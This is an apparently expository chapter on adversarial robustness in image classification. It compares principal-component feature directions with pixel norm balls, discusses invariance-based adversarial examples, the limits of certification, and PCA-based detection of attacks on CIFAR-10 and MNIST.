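This is the best evidence that principal components can follow lighting, but it applies only to one object, viewed from one position, when nothing except the light changes. The three images in the simple formula depend on the object's albedo and shape, so a different object has different lighting directions in pixel space. Aligned faces have similar shapes, so a shared set of components can work reasonably well for them. CIFAR-10 contains frogs and trucks in many positions, and no single pattern of shading fits them all.

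### Light multiplies, a component adds

Even a uniform change in light does not match a fixed component exactly. Suppose a photograph shows a white wall with a pixel value of 160 and a dark coat with a value of 40, and that pixel values are proportional to the light reaching the camera. Increasing the light by half multiplies both values by 1.5, giving 240 and 60, so the wall is still four times as bright as the coat. A component that brightens every pixel equally might instead add 50 to each value, giving 210 and 90. The wall is then only about 2.3 times as bright as the coat, which looks more like haze than stronger light.

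Taking the logarithm of every pixel value would solve this problem, because multiplying all values by 1.5 adds the same amount to every logarithm. Ordinary PCA on pixel values doesn't take logarithms, so adding a multiple of a component to an image best resembles a change in light when the multiple is small or the objects in the image have similar albedos.

A well-known training method accepts the approximation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used it for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in image recognition. They applied PCA to the colors of individual pixels instead of whole images. Each data point was one pixel's red, green and blue values, so the covariance matrix had only three rows and three columns. Every time a training image came up, they added the same three numbers to all of its pixels:

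α₁λ₁p₁ + α₂λ₂p₂ + α₃λ₃p₃

The vectors p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three principal components of the pixel colors, and λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are their eigenvalues. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. In most collections of photographs, red, green and blue rise and fall together, so p₁ is close to gray and mainly changes the brightness, while p₂ and p₃ change the tint.

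Krizhevsky and colleagues reasoned that changing the intensity and color of the light does not change an object's identity. Their method lowered the network's error rate by more than one percentage point, which is indirect evidence that shifts of this size preserve labels. A color component shifts every pixel by the same amount, so unlike a component of whole images, it cannot add a shape to the picture.

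The formula multiplies each weight by an eigenvalue, which is a variance, although a standard deviation would be more natural. Using the variance favors the first component more strongly and makes the strength of the change, relative to the pixel values, depend on their units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 multiplies them by 255 but multiplies the eigenvalues by 255².

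### Natural photographs produce waves

In unaligned photographs, the leading components have a simpler explanation than lighting. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, examined small patches of photographs of natural scenes. The correlation between neighboring pixels was about 0.9. It fell with distance but hardly depended on where in the patch the two pixels were. If the covariance between two pixels depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are waves of the form sin(ax + by + c), where x and y are the pixel's coordinates.

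The reason is easiest to see for a single row of pixels. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a pattern replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of all the pixels, and the weights depend only on distance. If the pattern is a wave, the two neighbors at distance h from position u contribute

sin(u + h) + sin(u − h) = 2 cos(h) sin(u)

This is the original wave multiplied by a constant. Adding the contributions from every distance also gives the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. The four-pixel example in the previous section had this property if we treat the row as a ring. Its two components, a flat pattern and an alternating one, are the slowest and fastest waves that four pixels can represent. In real images, the edges and the limited number of samples distort the waves somewhat.

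Slow waves have the most variance because natural images are mostly smooth. The first components are therefore broad transitions from light to dark, and later ones are increasingly fine stripes and checkerboards. Hyvärinen and colleagues found the first few meaningful, as rough edge detectors, but called those after about the 50th "just garbage". They had subtracted each patch's average brightness before computing the components. Without that step, all the pixels in a patch are positively correlated, and the first component brightens or darkens the whole patch.

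The pattern in a principal component is, on its own, little evidence that lighting caused it. A component that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like light from above, and one that is dark in the middle and bright around the edges looks like a well-lit background. But PCA would produce similar patterns from any collection of smooth images whose statistics do not depend on position, whatever caused their variation.

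High variance also says little about what a picture shows. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports an experiment in which networks had to classify CIFAR-10 images reduced to a subset of their principal components:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All except the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

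The network trained on the first 16 components classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, so it had learned those images but little that applied to new ones. This fits the idea that the leading components mostly hold properties like overall brightness, which vary a lot but are a poor guide to the class. Still, 43% accuracy is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the leading components contain some information about the class, and moving an image along them can change that information.

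### Overlapping causes and interchangeable axes

Principal components are always at right angles, but the effects of real causes often overlap. The hats in the earlier example occupy pixels that the lighting also changes, so the hat and lighting directions are about 77 degrees apart. If the shade of the hat and the strength of the light vary independently, the first principal component is about 24 degrees from uniform lighting, tilted toward the hat direction. It brightens the whole portrait, especially the hat. The second component brightens the hat and darkens everything else. Neither component matches either cause, even though nothing else varies in the data and the variances are known exactly.

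A component can also combine causes that vary together. If most of the bright photographs in a collection were taken outdoors, one component may represent both strong light and blue sky. PCA cannot separate the two because they usually increase together.

Another problem is that components with equal eigenvalues are not unique. If two components have the same variance, every direction in the plane they span has that variance too, so any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is equally valid. For a matte ball, Ramamoorthi calculated eigenvalues in the ratio 0.43, 0.24, 0.24, 0.023 and 0.023. The second and third components correspond to light from the side and light from above or below, but the ball looks the same from every angle, so two diagonal directions would be equally valid. For a face, the second and third eigenvalues are 0.33 and 0.16, which differ enough to fix the axes.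 The fourth and fifth are much closer together, and their components can swap order in real data.

Most principal components of natural images depend on which images are sampled. Hyvärinen and colleagues computed components for ten random samples of image patches. The first component was nearly the same each time, but the 100th was visibly different in every sample. They conclude that one "cannot really say what the 100th principal component is". A test that moves images along component 100 may therefore use a different direction if another laboratory repeats it with different training images.

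A PCA subspace is more stable than its axes. If two components with equal variance are both in the subspace, mixing them leaves it unchanged. The subspace is ambiguous only when the cutoff falls between them. An attack on the whole subspace can therefore be well defined even when most of its axes have no meaning.

### How an axis gets its name

To name a component, researchers usually add different amounts of it, such as −3, −1, 1 and 3 standard deviations, to an image or to the mean image. They then compare the resulting pictures and choose a word for what seems to change.

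Interpreting a principal component can go wrong, as the lighting components of faces show. Hallinan, whose photographs Belhumeur and colleagues used, had named the first five components frontal lighting, side lighting, lighting from above or below, extreme side lighting and lighting from a corner. Ramamoorthi calculated components that look almost identical to Hallinan's, but he objects to the names because all except the first have negative parts, and no lamp can emit negative light. The fourth and fifth are also patterns of order 2, which no single light source can produce.

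The first objection matters less when the component is used to change an existing image, because brightening one cheek while darkening the other reasonably imitates moving a lamp sideways. The second objection still holds, because moving along "extreme side lighting" does not correspond to moving a lamp.

A name chosen by eye for a principal component depends on the few images someone looked at, and several names may fit those images. A gradient from top to bottom could be "light from above", "more sky" or "a lower horizon". Long steps along the component are the easiest to interpret, but they are also the most likely to push pixels out of range, and clipping those pixels adds changes that are not part of the component.

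Controlled photographs would give much stronger evidence. One would photograph the same scene under two known lamps, subtract one picture from the other to get the change δ, and calculate how much of it lies along the component:

(vₖ · δ)² / ‖δ‖²

If δ has a length of 10 and its coefficient along the first component is 6, that component accounts for 36% of the squared change, and the other 64% is in other directions. It is just as important to check that the component's score hardly changes when the lamp stays the same but the person, pose or background changes. A component that passes the first test but fails this one responds to lighting but also to other things.

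### Images alone cannot identify the causes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even a better method than PCA cannot find the true causes without such checks, unless we make further assumptions about both the method and the data. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one real cause, such as the lamp, changes only one number in the representation.

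A case with two causes shows why. Let z₁ be the strength of the lamp and z₂ the size of the object. Suppose they are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A program could draw u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them back into z₁ and z₂, and render the picture. It would produce exactly the same collection of images as one that started from z₁ and z₂, so someone who has only the images cannot tell which pair produced them. But changing u₁ alone changes both the lamp and the object's size.

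This example relies on bell curves keeping their shape under rotation. Locatello and colleagues proved a more general theorem. For any two or more independent causes with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternatives in which every number depends on every true cause, while the images remain the same.

Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. An older theorem, which Locatello and colleagues cite, shows that independent causes can be recovered if they add up linearly and are not normally distributed. Photographs violate the linearity assumption because light multiplies albedo. PCA always gives an answer because it requires its directions to be at right angles and ranks them by variance, but those directions match the real causes only if the causes meet the same conditions.

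Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods that learn axes with generative models, on seven datasets with known causes. They tried six settings for each method and repeated every combination with 50 random starting points. The starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but the researchers could not reliably identify them without knowing the true causes, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. Two laboratories that run the same method on the same images may therefore get axes that mean different things. Labels can help, and so can known relations between images, such as successive frames of a video.

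Some recent work on robustness avoids the question by defining "semantic" through the data. Niazi and colleagues, for example, count any variation among an image's nearest neighbors as semantic, so no one has to name the direction. "Semantic" then describes how real images differ, and a person may not recognize the change.

### When a step changes the correct label

Even when a direction has a clear meaning, a step along it can be too long for a robustness test. Niazi and colleagues give the example of a lesion in an X-ray becoming slightly larger or smaller. A slight change should not affect a classifier's output, but a large one could change the diagnosis. Similarly, darkening a street scene preserves the label "bus" until the bus is no longer visible, but if the task is to distinguish day from night, the correct label changes much sooner.

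The length of a step does not show whether it has passed the limit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares two changes to ImageNet photographs with the same L_2 norm, one invisible and one that changes what the picture shows. This can happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small change in L_2. The paper also cites a case in which an L_infinity change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size has no such effect.

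The standard deviation along a component is not a reliable guide to how far an image can move before its label changes, since it may partly reflect differences between classes. A step of two standard deviations can preserve the label of one image and remove the main object from another. To find the limit for a given component, an experimenter would have to show people images altered by steps of several sizes and ask them to label each one.

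## How a feature-direction budget differs from a norm ball

Even slightly brightening a photograph is a large change when measured by a pixel norm. If 0.1 is added to all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 color image, where values range from 0 to 1, most people would see the same picture, somewhat brighter. The change has an L_infinity length of 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255. Its L_2 length is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, which is eleven times the usual budget of 0.5. A test that moves images along a brightness direction can include the brightened image, which both norm balls exclude.

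### A long segment and a shallow ball

Suppose a feature neighborhood allows uniform brightening by any amount from 0 to 0.1. This set is a one-dimensional segment with an L_2 length of 5.5. The L_2 ball has 3,072 dimensions but extends only 0.5 in each direction. The table compares the segment with both balls, ignoring clipping.

| Change | L_2 length | L_infinity length | L_2 ball, 0.5 | L_infinity ball, 8/255 | Brightness segment |
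|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten all values by 0.1 | 5.54 | 0.1 | outside | outside | inside |
| Brighten all values by 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.005 | inside | inside | inside |
| Raise half the values by 0.03, lower the rest by 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.03 | outside | inside | outside |
| Change a single value by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | inside | outside | outside |
| Move a white line by one pixel | 13.9 | 1 | outside | outside | outside |

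None of the three sets contains another. The segment stays inside the L_2 ball up to a brightening of 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps, and inside the L_infinity ball up to 0.031. A certificate for the L_2 ball covers the first 9% of the segment, and one for the L_infinity ball covers the first 31%. A certificate for the segment covers only a line within each ball.

The last row describes a vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background. Shifting the line one pixel sideways turns 32 pixels black and 32 white, which changes 192 values by the full range. Gilmer and colleagues use such shifts to show that a change can be subtle to people but large in every L_p norm. A fixed direction in pixel space does not capture shifts either, because the difference between the shifted image and the original depends on what the image shows. Capturing them requires a feature defined as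 a function of the image.

A long step along one direction can also change the score less than a short step in the worst direction. In the linear classifier from the first section, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 matches the sign of every weight and shifts the score by about 96m, where m is the average absolute weight. Brightening every value by 0.1 shifts the score by 0.1 times the sum of the weights, where positive and negative weights partly cancel. If their signs are random, the sum is typically around 55m in size, so the score shifts by about 5.5m. The brightening is about three times as long in L_2 as the attack but has about one seventeenth of the effect. A real network may depend on brightness much more than this, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

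### What each test assumes about the label

In both tests, the classifier is expected to keep the original label, but for different reasons. The researcher assumes that a change within a norm ball is too small to matter, and that people can see a change along a feature direction but would consider it irrelevant to the label. Both tests measure only whether the classifier's answer is stable, so a classifier can pass either one and still be wrong wherever the correct label changes within the set of allowed perturbations.

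No single budget suits every direction, because the length of a change does not determine whether it preserves the label. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) show this in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* by altering a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L_infinity length of 240/255, nearly the full range. After random noise, motion blur or a change in color saturation, the picture still showed a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. A ball large enough for the three harmless changes also includes the fourth, so a classifier that is robust on the whole ball must mislabel that image. A smaller ball avoids this error but leaves out the harmless changes.

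### Small changes that alter the class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* names the two resulting kinds of error. In a sensitivity-based adversarial example, the familiar kind, a small change alters the classifier's answer but not the correct label. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the classifier's answer stays the same even though a small change has altered the correct label, and ordinary robustness tests count this as a success.

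The researchers created invariance-based examples from MNIST digits. For each digit, their program looked for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original toward it within the budget. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labeled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

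| Budget in L_infinity | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% succeeded | 26% succeeded |
| 0.4 | 37% succeeded | 88% succeeded |

The larger budget is so much more effective because it lets an attacker remove most of the contrast between a stroke and its background. At 0.4, a white stroke can fade to 0.6 while the black background next to it rises to 0.4, so an old stroke can end up barely brighter than a new one. At 0.5, an attacker could turn any image into uniform gray. This is consistent with Goodfellow's measurement that the closest MNIST digits from different classes are 0.76 apart, which compares only digits in the dataset.

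These examples show that a valid robustness certificate doesn't guarantee correct classification, because it can cover images whose correct labels have changed. One of the tested networks was proven to return the dataset's label for 87% of test images under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples with that budget, the network returned the original label 96% of the time, but its output matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

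Adversarial training had a similar effect. Among the altered digits within 0.3 that people had relabeled, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, and a network trained with PGD at that budget gave it for none. Such training can succeed on the usual tests because a dataset may contain features that are very robust but don't define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half still helps predict the digit 8 after changes of up to 0.4, though a person would not define an 8 that way.

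MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so these failure rates do not transfer directly. But some CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels even after attacks limited to 8/255, so Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should be restricted to images that still fit their labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* also cites work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people.

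To solve the problem, a better distance measure would have to place every image closer to all images with the same correct label than to any image with a different one. The paper proves that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because one could then classify every image correctly by storing one labeled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. The proof applies to any distance, including one based on principal components, so a feature budget cannot be perfect either. It can fail if a step is too long or a direction leads toward another class.

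Partial knowledge of harmless changes still helps. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST made the networks agree with people more often on the invariance-based examples, but those trained with large budgets remained worse than an ordinary network.

Muthukumar and colleagues approach the problem from the opposite side, by identifying harmful directions instead of harmless ones. They call a direction u unsafe if moving the image far enough along it changes the correct label. If g(u) is the distance at which this happens, the threat of a change δ is

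threat(δ) = the largest value of max(δ·u, 0) / g(u) over all unsafe directions u

If the label changes after 10 units along u, a change with a component of 2 in that direction has a threat of at least 0.2. Movement of any length at right angles to u adds nothing to this term. In practice, the method estimates the unsafe directions from training images with other labels, so moving along one amounts to cross-fading one photograph into another. The allowed set has as many dimensions as the image, unlike a feature segment, and extends much farther in some directions than in others, unlike an L_2 ball. The method's weakness is that a change could introduce a new object without resembling a cross-fade to any particular training image.

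### Real attackers and pixel distance

Security is the most common justification for norm-ball research, yet few attackers have a reason to keep pixel changes small. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit:

- An indistinguishable change to a given input, which a person cannot detect
- A content-preserving change, such as a pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy
- Any input that looks or sounds innocent, such as an advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant
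- Any input that delivers certain content, such as spam or working malware
- Any input at all, such as whatever unlocks a stolen phone

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no real system whose attackers had to make their changes imperceptible. Being hard to detect often helped attackers, but they could usually succeed without it. People who illegally stream pay-per-view matches crop the picture or film a television screen, which changes nearly every pixel. In an often-cited example, an attacker alters a stop sign almost invisibly to confuse self-driving cars, but it would be easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

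Gilmer and colleagues tested a content-preserving attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defense at an L_infinity budget of 0.3. They protected every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke and let the attack change the remaining background freely. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six attempts and without any knowledge of the network. Enlarging the norm ball would not solve the problem, because the background changes were so large that a ball containing them would also contain other digits.

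This is evidence against relying on norm balls, but it does not establish that principal components are the right replacement. Uniformly brightening the background would be a feature direction, whereas the successful attack chose each background pixel separately. A pirate does not have to stay within ten principal components or a change of 8/255. Feature directions describe some of the changes an attacker could make while preserving the content, so a classifier that fails on them is vulnerable to that attacker, but one that passes may still fail on other changes.

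### Pixel balls rarely reach new images

A second criticism concerns certificates computed before deployment. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that, for MNIST, proofs that a classifier is correct throughout a ball around every training image would cover no new images.

One handwritten 1 from the test set shows why. The closest training image is 0.53 away in L_infinity, but an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 away from that training image. Any certified ball around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to reach the test image. Large distances between similar digits are likely in L_infinity because the distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. If one writer's stroke covers a pixel that another's leaves blank, their digits are almost 1 apart, however similar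 they look. Even the most similar pairs of digits with the same label were much farther apart than 0.05, the largest budget in a 2021 competition for verification software.

Geng and colleagues propose a different kind of set, based on the network's neurons. They record which neurons are active for nearly all training images of a class and which are inactive for nearly all of them. The set contains every input that produces this pattern, regardless of its pixel distance from any training image. For the digit 1, they proved that the network never gives such an input any other label, and 84% of the test images of that digit fit the pattern.

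The patterns in the 2023 paper included many neurons that the proof did not need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes removing neurons one at a time as long as the proof still holds. For the digits 0, 1 and 4, this reduced the patterns from more than 700 neurons to about 500 and increased their coverage of test images to between 97% and 99%. Balls with a radius of 0.2 still covered none of these images. An earlier version of the paper (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Boxes around three reference situations covered 4.2% of the region in which the network advises a weak left turn, while a pattern learned from the whole region and then simplified covered 32%.

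These results show how little of the input space a small ball covers, but they don't concern feature directions. An activation pattern depends on the network under test, so the set of inputs that share a pattern differs between networks. The set can also contain meaningless images, such as noise that the network confidently classifies as a 1. Proving that every input with the pattern receives that label does not make the label correct.

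Feature neighborhoods around training images would not cover most new images either. Two people's handwritten digits differ in the position, slant and thickness of every stroke, so changing the brightness of one will almost never produce the other. A few feature directions extend the guarantee only to the same picture under other conditions.

The criticism also has less force when the proof can be done after deployment. A system can compute a new ball around each input it receives and report whether its answer is constant there. Published certified accuracies are computed this way, with balls centered on test images. A successful check proves that the answer is stable, though not that it is correct. Geng and colleagues themselves call local neighborhoods a "fair and effective testbed" for robustness.

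### What the norm ball has in its favor

A norm and a radius specify a norm ball exactly, whereas a feature set depends on the data or model that supplied its directions. Muthukumar and colleagues criticize norm balls, but they point out that an attacker can fool any learned measure of visual similarity as well as the classifier.

A norm ball includes every direction, up to its radius. Robustness within the ball therefore covers directions that have little variance or no name, which an attacker who can edit an image file could use. Robustness over a feature set guarantees nothing about changes outside its axes. With ten axes and 3,072 pixel values, the test never moves the image in 3,062 independent directions.

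Measurements of what classifiers accept suggest that these neglected directions matter. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and computed the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the resulting images. From these they calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to the variance:

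(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the number of directions if the variance is the same along each. For the four-pixel example in an earlier section, with eigenvalues of 16, 1, 0 and 0, it is 289/257, or about 1.1. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class had a ratio of about 10. The images that an ordinary network confidently placed in that class looked like noise and had a ratio of about 3,060, almost the maximum of 3,072.

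Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy in the L_infinity ball tended to have a lower ratio. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, far above that of real images. In a few of their classes with the lowest ratios, images generated from noise began to look like horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small step can take a photograph of a dog into the region for "cat". In a simplified model where the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid, they calculated that the expected squared distance from a random image to the region falls by about one sixth of a unit for every dimension the region gains.

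The ratio of 3,060 mainly shows how little the noise had to change before the network became confident, because random noise already varies almost equally in all 3,072 dimensions. The ratio of 10 for real images understates how many directions are needed to describe them, because the formula squares the eigenvalues and so gives small ones almost no weight. A network given only the components after the first 512 still classified about 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Still, the experiment shows that networks can be confidently wrong on inputs far from any that a change in lighting or color would produce, and a test along a few feature axes would miss those inputs.

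### When the pixel metric and the data disagree

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that small pixel changes are so effective because classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people barely notice. The attacker's budget measures the size of a change in pixels, but the classifier responds to its size relative to how much the data varies in that direction. If the data varies little in that direction, even a tiny pixel change can have a large effect on the classifier.

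The paper studies this with two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix S. The most accurate classifier computes the score xᵀS⁻¹μ and chooses the class by its sign. Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides by the variance in each direction, so the classifier gives the most weight to directions in which a small difference is informative.

In the four-pixel example, the light and pattern directions have variances of 16 and 1. Suppose the mean of one class is 4 units along the light direction and 1 unit along the pattern direction, which is one standard deviation in each. The weights are 4/16 = 0.25 for light and 1/1 = 1 for pattern, so an image at the class mean has a score of 0.25 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 2. To bring the score to zero, an attacker could move the image 8 units along the light direction or 2 units along the pattern direction. Both moves are two standard deviations long. But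 in L_2 distance, the pattern move is a quarter as long as the light move, so an attacker with an L_2 budget would change mostly the pattern.

The paper proves that this mismatch determines how vulnerable the classifier is. Instead of a fixed budget, its attacker pays a price C for the size of the change. Up to a constant factor, the attack adds the following amount to the loss for each principal component with eigenvalue λ:

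(Cλ / (Cλ − 1))² − 1

With C = 2, the component with λ = 16 adds 0.07 and the one with λ = 1 adds 3, for a total of 3.07. Splitting the same total variance equally, with λ = 8.5 for both, would reduce the total to 0.26. For a given total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction, because pixel distance and distance relative to the data then agree.

Adversarial training in this model makes the classifier act as if the data varied more equally. It replaces each eigenvalue λ with

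λ/2 + c + √(cλ + λ²/4)

where c grows with the attacker's budget. For c = 1, the eigenvalues 16 and 1 become about 17.9 and 2.6. The classifier's weight for pattern was four times its weight for light, and it is now only 1.7 times as large. This makes the classifier harder to attack in L_2 but less accurate on unaltered data, because it no longer makes full use of an informative direction.

One experiment supports the central idea for real photographs, which are not Gaussian. The researchers gave every CIFAR-10 training image a tiny adversarial change toward a randomly chosen class and labeled it as that class. Nearly all of the labels looked wrong to people, but a network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary images. The paper does not claim that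 every adversarial example arises this way.

This explanation complicates the case for measuring changes relative to the data. A budget in standard deviations allows the least change in the low-variance directions that an L_2 attacker exploits in the Gaussian model. A classifier may do well on such a test because the test leaves out the most damaging changes, yet be no safer from someone who can edit the pixels.

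### Security and natural variation

How much that omission matters depends on the purpose of the test. A security test checks whether an attacker can find any change that causes an error, so a single failure in a huge set counts. A rare failure matters little in a reliability test, which measures how often errors occur under ordinary conditions. If a traffic camera misreads a sign only at one light level that occurs for an hour a year, its reliability hardly suffers, but an attacker with a lamp could produce that light every night.

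For reliability, feature directions are more suitable than a norm ball. Lighting, color and blur vary by amounts that engineers can measure, and the resulting changes are often far outside a norm ball. The worst combination of pixel changes inside the ball almost never arises by chance, because a random change typically has only about 1/√3,072, or 1.8%, of its length along any given direction, including the one an attacker would choose.

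For security, the right set of perturbations depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only move a lamp is limited to roughly a feature neighborhood, although real light does not follow a principal component exactly. An attacker who can edit the file can change every pixel, so testing along a few feature directions does not show that the classifier can withstand them. A norm ball includes all the directions available to that attacker, but the researcher chooses its size, and the attacker can make larger changes. A system that faces both bad weather and attackers who edit files needs both kinds of test.

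Making a network robust to attacks also reduces its accuracy in ordinary use. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. We can make a similar estimate for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which was 7.9 points less accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered images and reached 45.8% accuracy under attack. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one is more accurate overall only when attacks make up more than 7.9 / (7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%, of the inputs.

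In a paper coauthored with Goodfellow, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space is easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees, arguing that volume is usually irrelevant because the fast gradient sign method reliably finds errors in a set of images with zero volume. By the same reasoning, a segment along a feature direction can matter even though it has zero volume in pixel space. In his view, a test's value depends on how closely it matches the conditions of use. A designer can estimate lighting conditions from ordinary photographs, but the share of inputs that will come from attackers is usually unknown before deployment.

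## Whether classifiers fail along principal components

In the Gaussian model of the previous section, an attacker with an L_2 budget gains most from low-variance components. Experiments on real networks support this only in part. Ordinary attacks rely heavily on low-variance components, but attacks restricted to the leading components also fool most networks most of the time. The first evidence came from attempts to detect adversarial examples.

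### Late components as a warning sign

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noticed that adversarial images put more weight than ordinary images on the late principal components, those with the least variance. They proposed using this difference to detect attacks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the experiment on MNIST. They computed all 784 components, attacked every test image, and averaged the size of the scores along each component separately for ordinary and attacked digits. The averages matched for the first components and differed substantially for the late ones. The detector caught attackers who were unaware of it.

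The cause was that MNIST centers each digit on a black canvas, so the pixels near the border are almost always 0. The last components consist mainly of these border pixels, and the final 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An attack that brightens a border pixel even slightly therefore produces a score on these components that no real digit has. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

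A rough calculation shows why the late components of CIFAR-10 reveal so little. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the total variance of an image is 3,072 × 0.25², or 192. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of that, so the standard deviation along each is about 0.006. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average L_2 length of 0.169. If that length were spread evenly over all components, the change along each would be about 0.003. This is half the standard deviation of a late component, so it is hard to distinguish from the normal variation among photographs.

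The detector also failed on MNIST once the attacker knew about it. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to changing only the first k principal components. The resulting images still fooled the classifier and the detector did not flag them, so adversarial examples also exist within the leading components.

Another early detector applied PCA to the values inside a network instead of to the pixels. Its designers reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet without a false alarm. Carlini and Wagner tested this stage against their own stronger attack. On MNIST, it caught 62% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 37% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 56% and wrongly flagged 40%.

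### Where the gradient points

A detector takes the whole image as input, and the perturbation is only a small part of it. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead examines the classifier's gradient, because it shows the direction in which an attacker would perturb the image.

They start from the fact that training and test accuracy depend only on how the classifier responds to real images, which lie on or near the data manifold. Adding any function that equals zero on the manifold would leave the classifier's accuracy the same, but could completely change its response to perturbations that move an image off the manifold.

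If data lie on a sheet with small ripples, with one class on the crests and the other in the troughs, a flat plane at medium height separates the classes perfectly and is easy to learn, but a small push up or down moves any point across it. A boundary that cuts the sheet vertically between crests and troughs would be more robust, but it would have to follow every ripple. Li and colleagues propose that networks tend to learn something like the flat plane, so their gradients point mostly away from the data manifold, which they call gradient leaking.

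To measure it, they use the leading principal components as a stand-in for the manifold. If g is the gradient at an image, the share of it in the first d components is

α_d = [(g·v₁)² + (g·v₂)² + … + (g·v_d)²] / ‖g‖²

The value lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means most of the gradient has leaked. In the previous section's four-pixel classifier, with weights of 0.25 for light and 1 for pattern, the light direction accounts for 94% of the variance. α₁ is 0.0625/1.0625, or 5.9%.

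The share α_d also determines how much longer an attack must be if it stays within the leading components. A linear classifier's score changes by at most ε‖g‖ when the input moves a distance ε. If the move has to stay within the first d components, the limit is ε‖g‖√α_d, so the attack must be 1/√α_d times as long to have the same effect. With a share of 4%, it must be five times as long.

Li and colleagues trained a DenseNet and a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table compares the networks' gradients with the images and with chance. On average, a random direction has a share of d/3,072 in the first d principal components.

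| Components | Share of image energy | Chance share | DenseNet gradient | Wide-ResNet gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 300 | 96.85% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| First 800 | 99.40% | 26.0% | 27.3% | 35.2% |

Both gradients have only about half the chance share in the first 300 components, so the networks respond less to broad, high-variance changes than to random ones. Subtracting the rows shows that components 301 to 800 hold 23.3% of one gradient and 29.6% of the other, against a chance share of 16.3%. The remaining 2,272 components, which have the lowest variance, hold slightly less than chance in both networks. The networks therefore use useful detail in the middle of the spectrum, which agrees with the earlier experiment in which a network classified about 85% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without the first 512 components.

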